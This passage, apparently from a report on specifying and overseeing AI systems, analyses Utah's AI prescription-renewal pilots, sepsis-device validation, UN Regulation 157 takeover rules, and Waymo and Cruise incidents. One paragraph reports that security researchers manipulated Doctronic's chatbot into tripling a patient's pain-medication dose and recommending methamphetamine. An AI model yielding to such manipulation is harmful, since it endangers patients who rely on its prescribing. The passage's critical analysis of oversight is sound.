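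The FDA (2026) published a summary of results for 7,732 encounters. Specificity was 89.5%, which easily passed. Sensitivity was 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%, so even the point estimate was too low to pass. The device flagged 185 of 233 patients with sepsis and needed to flag about 198. The FDA still cleared it on the totality of the evidence, including the results for individual flags, 11.7% of which were correct.

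The study's time window is a bigger problem for a hospital that wants early warnings. The study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so a flag ten hours after onset would have counted, even though the patient might already have been on antibiotics. The published sensitivity doesn't show how many patients the device flagged in time to change their treatment, so a hospital would have to measure that itself.

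## AI prescribing in Utah under a written agreement

Utah is testing whether software can make one kind of treatment decision itself. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for long-term medicines. The system comes from Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Physicians approve every renewal at first, but the plan is for them to check only a sample eventually. State and federal laws don't technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

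The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title. It includes the company's safety plan and the full list of drugs, so anyone can compare it with the seven parts of a capability specification:

| Part | What the agreement provides |
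|---|---|
| Intended use | Renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Operating conditions | 192 listed drugs, a verified identity and a verified prescription |
| Acceptance criteria | Names of measures, without values |
| Confidence output | None |
| Deferral rule | Unclear, complex or worrying cases go to a physician |
| Receiver | A Utah-licensed physician, with no deadline |
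| Monitoring | Monthly reports, and physician review that loosens in three phases |

### How a renewal works

The safety plan describes these steps:

1. The patient proves his or her identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
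4. The system asks about eight things: the drug and how the patient takes it, the condition it treats, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests that are due, allergies, and symptoms.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The system is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. These limits are the clearest part of the agreement, because a tester can check each one with a yes-or-no question.

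The drug list fits the stated limits less well. The plan calls for drugs with low potential for abuse, but the list included butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. It also includes cough and diarrhoea medicines, which few people need for months, and the painkiller ketorolac. The US label for ketorolac tablets limits use to five days, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. The office later removed butalbital and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

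The agreement barely specifies which patients are in scope. It sets no age limit and doesn't exclude pregnant women or people with kidney disease, so the system has to recognise from the answers to its questions when a listed drug is unsafe for a patient.

The deferral rule is also vague. A case must go to a physician when information conflicts, when the patient may have a complication from the drug, or when the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't state. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. But if the system can't match the patient to the prescription, it shows an apology and an email address for technical support. It then abstains without deferring to a clinician, which could leave someone who is running out of blood pressure tablets without medical help.

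### How review loosens, and what can stop the pilot

A physician checks every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives a renewal. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of results.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including the share of requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and, later, patient satisfaction. It sets no required values for these measures, although the office writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement before its supervision loosens. The share of requests approved is an odd benchmark because a higher figure could mean either better judgement or less caution.

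Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each were reviewed by physicians, how often the physicians and the AI agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline for this, and a patient who goes to hospital with a side effect may never tell the company.

Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The state can also cancel it if Doctronic breaks its obligations and offers no adequate plan to fix the problem. Otherwise it lasts 12 months, with one possible extension. It has no clause of the kind Kelly proposes, under which a stated number of errors leads to a stated action.

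### What 99% agreement measures

According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, and this figure helped inform the state's approval. The figure comes from a study whose authors include the company's two founders. The study compared the AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 online urgent-care visits, and the treatment plans "aligned" in 496 of the visits.

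Urgent care and prescription renewal are different tasks, and a system could do well at the first and badly at the second. A patient with a sore throat needs a diagnosis and a first treatment, while a patient who has taken the same tablet for three years needs someone to notice if it has become unsafe.

The measure also seems loose. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits and differed in the other 95. The treatment plans failed to align in only four visits, so they aligned in at least 91 of the 95 where the diagnoses differed. Many minor illnesses call for the same care, which may explain most of this, but it makes agreement on treatment weak evidence that the AI understood what was wrong.

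A more basic problem would remain even if the study had used renewals. Most renewal requests are safe, so a system can agree with physicians almost all the time and still approve every dangerous one. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that a physician would recognise all of them. Here are two invented systems:

| | Approves everything | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests approved, of 985 | 985 | 900 |
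| Unsafe requests stopped, of 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Agreement with the physician | 98.5% | 91.4% |

The cautious system is far safer, although its agreement is seven points lower. An acceptance criterion should therefore limit the share of unsafe requests that the AI approves, and count unnecessary escalations separately.

Agreement can also be high because the physician and the AI make the same mistake. In the pilot, reviewers judge a renewal from the information the AI has collected, so if the AI never asked about a symptom, neither assessment takes it into account. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also be biased towards it, as the radiologists in the automation-bias experiment were. Some reviews should therefore start with a new patient interview by a physician who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation.

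### Results of the first five months

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

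For every 1,000 requests, that means the AI recommended 720 renewals, and the first physician reviewer accepted about 655 of them. It escalated the other 280, and the physician agreed with about 193 of those escalations. Overall, the physician agreed with the AI on about 85% of requests. That is well below 99.2%, but much of the gap comes from escalations the physician thought unnecessary, which do less harm than wrong approvals.

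A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, and the remaining differences reflect expected disagreement between reviewers. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had accepted.

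The 97% figure leaves about 3% of recommended renewals, or one in 33, to which both physicians objected. If each physician had objected to a random 9% of renewals, both would have objected to the same one less than 1% of the time. Some of the objections therefore probably concern real gaps in what the AI had collected. From the second phase on, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

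The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, adds that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This standard is fairer than perfect agreement and resembles Berry's proposal to base requirements on human performance. But two physicians may disagree only about harmless matters, such as whether a blood test can wait a month, while a system with the same rate of disagreement could approve dangerous renewals that both physicians would stop.

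According to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. These results are reassuring about the AI and physicians working together, but they can't show how safe the AI would be alone, because physicians had approved every renewal. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

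### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

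The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asked the questions a clinician would, and that a physician still approved every renewal.

That last point is a good reason not to suspend the first phase. If physicians review every request, stopping the pilot would remove little risk and end the collection of data that might settle the dispute. But this doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, when the AI would act first. The American College of Physicians focused on those phases in its own letter, opposing any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It argued that a doctor can discover that a patient is getting worse when reviewing a refill request.

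The board's description of refills is probably too generous to ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, though it notes that precise national data are scarce. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency supply of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without asking the prescriber. An AI that asks eight sets of questions every time may well do better than a tired doctor clearing a queue. The pilot would need a comparison group of ordinary refills to test this, but the agreement doesn't provide for one.

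John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, raised a stronger objection in Fortune (2026). He argued that even a small error rate can cause real harm when a system handles many patients. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, 100,000 renewals would affect 100 people. A careless doctor could have the same error rate but would see far fewer patients. Doctors also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a single system can repeat the same mistake with every patient who takes the same unusual combination of drugs.

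The state's main argument is that AI prescribing could help patients who now go without medicine. Its memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, but that figure includes patients who can't afford their drugs. The share that faster renewals could prevent is unknown, so the benefit needs to be measured as well as the risk.

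Security researchers raised another concern in March after tricking Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent unauthorised controlled substances. That is plausible if ordinary code checks each renewal against the drug list and the recorded dose, because nothing a user types in conversation can change the rules in that code. The agreement omits how Doctronic enforces these limits, which a specification should describe.

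### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, while a doctor's electronic health record also holds laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses and notes. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to stop a drug because his kidneys are failing, but doesn't prescribe a replacement. The dispensing record may still show the old prescription as active. If the patient misunderstood or forgot the advice, the AI could approve a renewal even after asking every required question.

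The original doctor may not notice either. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert primary care doctors to its renewals and leaves patients to tell them, though it sends the data to Surescripts.

The office's memorandum of 6 May considered three options:

- **Option A:** renew only if the AI can retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient accepts a free video visit with a clinician.
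- **Option B:** recommend both, but let patients decline and record why.
- **Option C:** change nothing.

It recommended Option B, mainly because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, such as those that need regular laboratory tests. But the same memorandum shows that the list did contain drugs for which the record matters. It describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also sensibly proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and that patients have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

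The office's second concern was access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But Option A would have excluded only people whose record was unavailable and who also declined the free visit. The visit does take time, and it can't replace a missing blood test. A middle course would apply Option A only to drugs for which a laboratory result could change the decision. The physicians' requests for laboratory results support this approach, and the office's extra conditions already partly implement it.

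The memorandum also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and generally capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked the company to remove the denial and not to apply the cap to renewals. Patients can still sue, but the state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they had no part in. That commitment is hard to reconcile with the office's claim in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched".

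### The later agreements

The office has since approved renewal pilots by August AI and Legion Health, and a pilot by Nolla Health that goes beyond renewals. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the conditions on Legion's pilot, which include the numerical thresholds that Doctronic's agreement lacks and a weak time limit. Urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, or three eight-hour working days.

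Nolla's pilot began in October 2026 and lets the AI diagnose acne and write a first prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes its three stages of physician review:

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe topical treatments |
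| Physician approves first | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Then | 5% to 10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, yet Nolla's AI has the fewest cases reviewed. The justification is that its mistakes should do less harm. It can prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and never isotretinoin, a much stronger oral acne drug. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or impaired organs. Doctronic's agreement doesn't list patients its AI must turn away or escalate.

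Nolla's other conditions also fix gaps in the first agreement. The office requires two independent physicians to approve each early prescription. Severe adverse events must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and any such event automatically returns every case to physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from limiting its legal liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The sampling frequency for the last stage still needs settling, because the office's own description gives a monthly sample of at least 10% instead of a weekly one.

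The thresholds also need a definition of agreement. Using Doctronic's 91% figure, its system would fail both Legion's and Nolla's criteria. Using its 97% figure, which includes the second physician's opinion, the system would pass Nolla's but still fail Legion's. A company could therefore change the result by choosing how to count agreement.

### How many reviewed cases are enough

If an error occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* reviewed cases is

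$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For Nolla's first 100 patients and an error that occurs once in 200 cases, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The reviewers are more likely to miss the error than to see it. The table gives the chances for the review periods in the three agreements, along with the highest error rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no errors at all:

| Cases reviewed | Error once in 200 | Error once in 1,000 | Highest rate if reviewers see none |
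|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 71% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 92% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 99.8% | 71% | 0.24% |

Reviewers checking Nolla's 500 cases would therefore probably find an error that occurs once in 200 cases, but not one that occurs once in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs less than once in 1,000 cases, they would have to check 2,995 cases without finding it. Checking 500 cases may be enough for a cream that irritates the skin, but even 1,250 are too few for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

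These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, the chance of finding a one-in-200 error falls from 39% to 22% over 100 cases, and from 92% to 71% over 500. Reviewers are least likely to notice errors that come from missing information.

The cases also have to include the drugs in question. Doctronic's original rule would have loosened review after 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, so physicians might never have seen a renewal of some of them. The office has since required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group advances. This is a large improvement, but if the groups match the classes on the drug list, the largest group would be the roughly 50 drugs for pain and inflammation, with an average of about five prescriptions per drug.

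Reviewed cases are also evidence only about the version of the system that produced them. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians found it too cautious. The agreement allows regular updates and doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, has warned that vendors may substantially change a tool after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first received. An update that loosens approvals should return the affected drugs to the first phase.

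Sampling in the last phase finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals a month and one of them contains a dangerous error. With a 10% sample, reviewers would see about one in ten of these errors, or one every ten months. With a 5% sample, they would see about one every 20 months. Physicians could find dangerous errors sooner in the same hours by reviewing more of the riskiest renewals, such as blood thinners for older patients, and fewer renewals of allergy tablets.

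Nolla must also show that it missed no "hard stops", such as pregnancy, before it can advance. If only ten of the first 100 patients have such a condition, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% even if it catches all ten. Waiting for enough real patients would take a long time. If 1.5% of requests are unsafe, it would take about 40,000 requests without a mistake to show that the AI approves fewer than one in 200 of the unsafe ones.

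Testers can instead invent about 600 patients, each with a reason the prescription should be refused, and count how many the AI approves. The office already plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards in pilots like Nolla's. These tests should include patients who forget a diagnosis, misname a drug or leave out a pregnancy, because otherwise a system that handles only complete and honest answers could pass every test and still fail in use.

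## Automated driving and handing back control

When Utah's prescribing AI passes a renewal to a physician, the patient can usually wait a day. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, so a driver who first has to put down a phone and look around may respond too late. A specification for automated driving therefore has to state what the car does until a person takes over, and what it does if nobody takes over.

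Both depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the driving industry's term for operating conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives a definition from UN guidance: the conditions under which an automated driving feature "is designed to operate". These can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A clinic can keep an eye-screening system within its operating conditions by choosing which patients to photograph, but a car can leave its ODD mid-journey when fog comes down or a road crew closes a lane, and it has to detect this itself.

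What happens next depends on the kind of system. Driver assistance performs only part of the driving, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. The UN's rule for such systems, published on EUR-Lex, treats them as Level 2 on a standard industry scale. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its ODD but may prompt the driver to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, because a driver may not be available. SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, could leave a doubtful object to the driver, who was already driving, but a Level 3 car can't do that because its driver may be watching a film instead of the road.

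### What the car must detect

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it. The figures below come from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the amended text that took effect in January 2023 and raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four later supplements, and its summaries mention no change to the detection ranges or takeover times.

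The driver may switch the system on only where the road bars pedestrians and cyclists and a physical barrier separates oncoming traffic. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the sensors reliably detect a road user, and an independent test body checks this on a track. The minimum range depends on the car's top speed under automation. The last three columns are calculated from the first two, using the regulation's assumed braking of 5 m/s²:

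| Top speed | Minimum range | Braking distance | Time left before braking must start | Distance covered in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s | 361 m |

Unlike most of SMIRK's thresholds, these ranges follow from the task, because the car must detect an obstacle in time to stop. If rain shortens the range or the road is slippery, the car must slow down accordingly.

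At 130 km/h, an obstacle at the edge of the minimum range is only about four seconds away. The regulation gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, so the car can't depend on them to avoid such an obstacle. It must stop by itself before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any operating speed. It must also avoid hitting the car in front if that car brakes as hard as it can.

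The requirement is weaker for a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. The automated car must avoid a collision only if the time to collision (TTC), measured when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm over the lane marking, satisfies

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}.$$

Here *v*ᵣₑₗ is the difference in speed. The first term is the shortest time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² can still remove that difference before the cars touch, and the second adds about a third of a second for reacting. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

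At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across the road in plain view. At higher speeds, it only has to reduce the potential for a collision. Where no specific rule applies, it must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, a standard that is much harder to test than a distance in metres.

### The transition demand

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the car must issue one depends on the cause:

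| Cause | When the demand must start |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before it if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | When the car detects it |
| A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately |
| Driver out of the seat for more than a second, or unbuckled | Immediately |
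| Driver seems unavailable | After at most 15 seconds of warning |

The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds.

If the driver doesn't respond to a demand at 130 km/h, the sequence is:

1. **At 0 seconds**, the car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or vibration. Built-in screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving. The car keeps driving.
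2. **By 4 seconds**, the warning must become stronger and include vibration.
3. **From 10 seconds**, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s².
4. **At about 19 seconds**, it comes to a standstill if it started at the earliest moment and braked at 4 m/s².

The system then switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it without restarting the engine. The manoeuvre may begin immediately after a severe failure. In other cases, the clause requires a wait of at least ten seconds but sets no maximum.

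The car would have to issue its demand about 520 metres before a planned exit if it kept its speed for the first ten seconds. It may have far less warning of roadworks. If it detects a blocked lane at 150 metres, it has to start braking almost at once and will stop before the driver's ten seconds are over.

Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too. Any system that operates above 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder if there is one and the way is clear. Otherwise it stops in its own lane.

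### Whether ten seconds is enough

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when they held a phone or tablet. Regulation 157 requires the car to blank its own screens, but that requirement doesn't extend to handheld devices.

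The average is short partly because many experimenters gave drivers little time to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put no time pressure on 26 drivers in a motorway simulator. The drivers either watched the system or read a magazine until the car asked them to take over. Half of those watching responded within about 4.5 seconds, and half of those reading within about 6. The slowest response took 25.7 seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car could already have been standing still for more than six seconds before a driver that slow responded.

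Ten seconds therefore seems enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but it is less clear that they will drive well afterwards. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had drivers in a simulator use a tablet computer until a warning came, either five or seven seconds before they had to act. Those with five seconds reacted faster, but their reactions were generally worse.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured steering after the automation switched off. For some drivers it switched off at regular intervals, and for others when they had looked away from the road for too long. Both groups took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, although those who could predict the switch did better. The gap between four seconds to take the wheel and 35 to steer steadily is large enough to matter, even though simulator results may not carry over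 exactly to real roads, because participants expect to be tested and can't get hurt.

The regulation tests only the start of this process. If the driver takes the wheel, the car must confirm that he or she is attentive before switching off, and looking at the road or a mirror is enough. A driver can meet that condition without noticing a motorcycle in the next lane. The car may also reduce its steering support gradually, but doesn't have to.

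A specification should cover how well the driver performs after the handover as well as how soon the handover happens, as it should for clinicians who receive deferred cases. It could limit how often drivers drift out of their lane in the 40 seconds after taking over. Some of the evidence will already exist, because the regulation requires each car to record the time of every transition demand and every deactivation. Regulators could use those records to find out how long real drivers take to take over.

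### Stopping without a driver

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat, so the choice of where and how to stop matters even more. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, but a requirement to "reach a safe stop" must also include detecting when the car must not move.

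The car also has to recognise when it needs to stop. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had trouble with this in 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

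California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from all state freeways from 11 November. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* gives no date for that.

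Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else too, which affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

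If the cars' operational design domain (ODD) excluded construction closures, the cars failed to detect that they had left it. If the ODD included closures, the cars failed at a task they were supposed to handle. A better stopping manoeuvre would not have helped in either case, because a car has to detect a closure before it can stop for it. Regulation 157 has the same weakness, since it requires the car to ask the driver to take over for unplanned roadworks only once the car detects them.

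### A good average and an unmet requirement

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This doesn't conflict with the DMV's finding.

The most obvious reason is that the two measure different things. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash, even if road workers had to jump out of its way. The analysis also ends in June, before the November incidents.

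Even if such errors did cause injuries, Waymo's average injury crash rate would barely change. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes an active closure, and Waymo's cars cause injury crashes there at 100 times the human rate, putting road workers at much greater risk. Waymo's overall rate is now 18% of the human rate, and these miles would add 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, or one percentage point. The reported reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%.

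The average may also be a poor guide to safety on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so city streets probably account for most of the miles. Crashes at freeway speed are more likely to kill, but deaths are too rare for their rate to be measured quickly. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the US average. Waymo's total for all roads is about that large, but its software changed many times over those miles.

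A fleet-wide average is still the right evidence for whether driverless taxis reduce injuries overall. The ban could cause some injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. But road workers didn't choose to take part, and three cars made the same mistake in one closure, which suggests a shared fault that could recur at any similar site. The DMV's response was also fairly narrow, since it removed freeways from the permitted operating conditions but left the city service running.

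Waymo should have to meet a criterion based on closures instead of miles before it returns. As with Utah's prescription reviews, showing that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests with no entries. Most of these tests could be run in simulation or on roads closed to the public, but they should include closures that are missing from the car's map, badly marked, or blocked only by a police car across the lane.

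### What remote staff can do

When a driverless car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can request help from a person over a mobile connection. Engineers distinguish remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes remote assistance. Staff can see live images from the car, answer questions it sends, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car's software remains in control and can reject their suggestions.

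This arrangement suits a car that has stopped in front of confusing traffic cones, but it can't prevent a collision at speed. At 65 mph a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it must slow down or stop safely before anyone answers. The car also has to detect that it needs help, and it may never send a request if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

Remote staff can be overloaded as well. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. Waymo later wrote that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and the delays had added to congestion. An hourly average would not have revealed the problem, because one event caused many cars to send requests at once. A specification should therefore set a maximum response time for the busiest hour it plans for,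 and state what the cars do when nobody answers in time.

### The newer UN rule

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft UN Regulation 185, covers both systems that can fall back on a driver and systems that can't. It isn't in force yet, but under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

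Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company, summarises the main requirements. Within its ODD, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. If it relies on a person, it must check that the person is ready before handing over, and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), clarifies that systems must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the ODD, whether or not they rely on a person. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its own mandatory standard in July, with a similar duty for Level 3 cars. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

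The new UN rule depends less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the new rule relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. This makes sense for roadworks, since no list of track tests could include every arrangement of cones, signs and police cars. But it gives assessors more discretion, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same car.

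GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed supplement under which Regulation 157 would not apply to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rule. Manufacturers of those systems would then not be bound by Regulation 157's ten seconds, so their safety cases should state how long drivers get to take back control and include evidence that they can drive safely afterwards.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance among the topics that the first versions of the UN rules don't address. Until later versions do, national regulators will have to decide how quickly remote staff must answer and how many cars each of them may look after.

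## What US and European rules require

Under American and European rules for medical AI, the manufacturer states what its system is for, and assessors judge the evidence against that statement. These rules contain almost no numerical requirements like those in UN Regulation 157, which fixes how many metres ahead a car must detect other road users and how many seconds a driver gets to respond.

In the United States, the FDA usually regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Makers have three main routes to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo classification, as the eye-screening system IDx-DR did, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

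### The FDA's draft guidance

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what the agency wants to see. It was issued in January 2025 and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A year earlier it was on the FDA's lower-priority list. Even the final version won't be binding, since device makers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

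The draft defines validation as objective evidence that the "requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, and the agency asks them not to use the word that way in their submissions. The maker has to describe the users, their training, the setting and how much of the existing work the device automates. It also has to set its success criteria before the study and justify them clinically.

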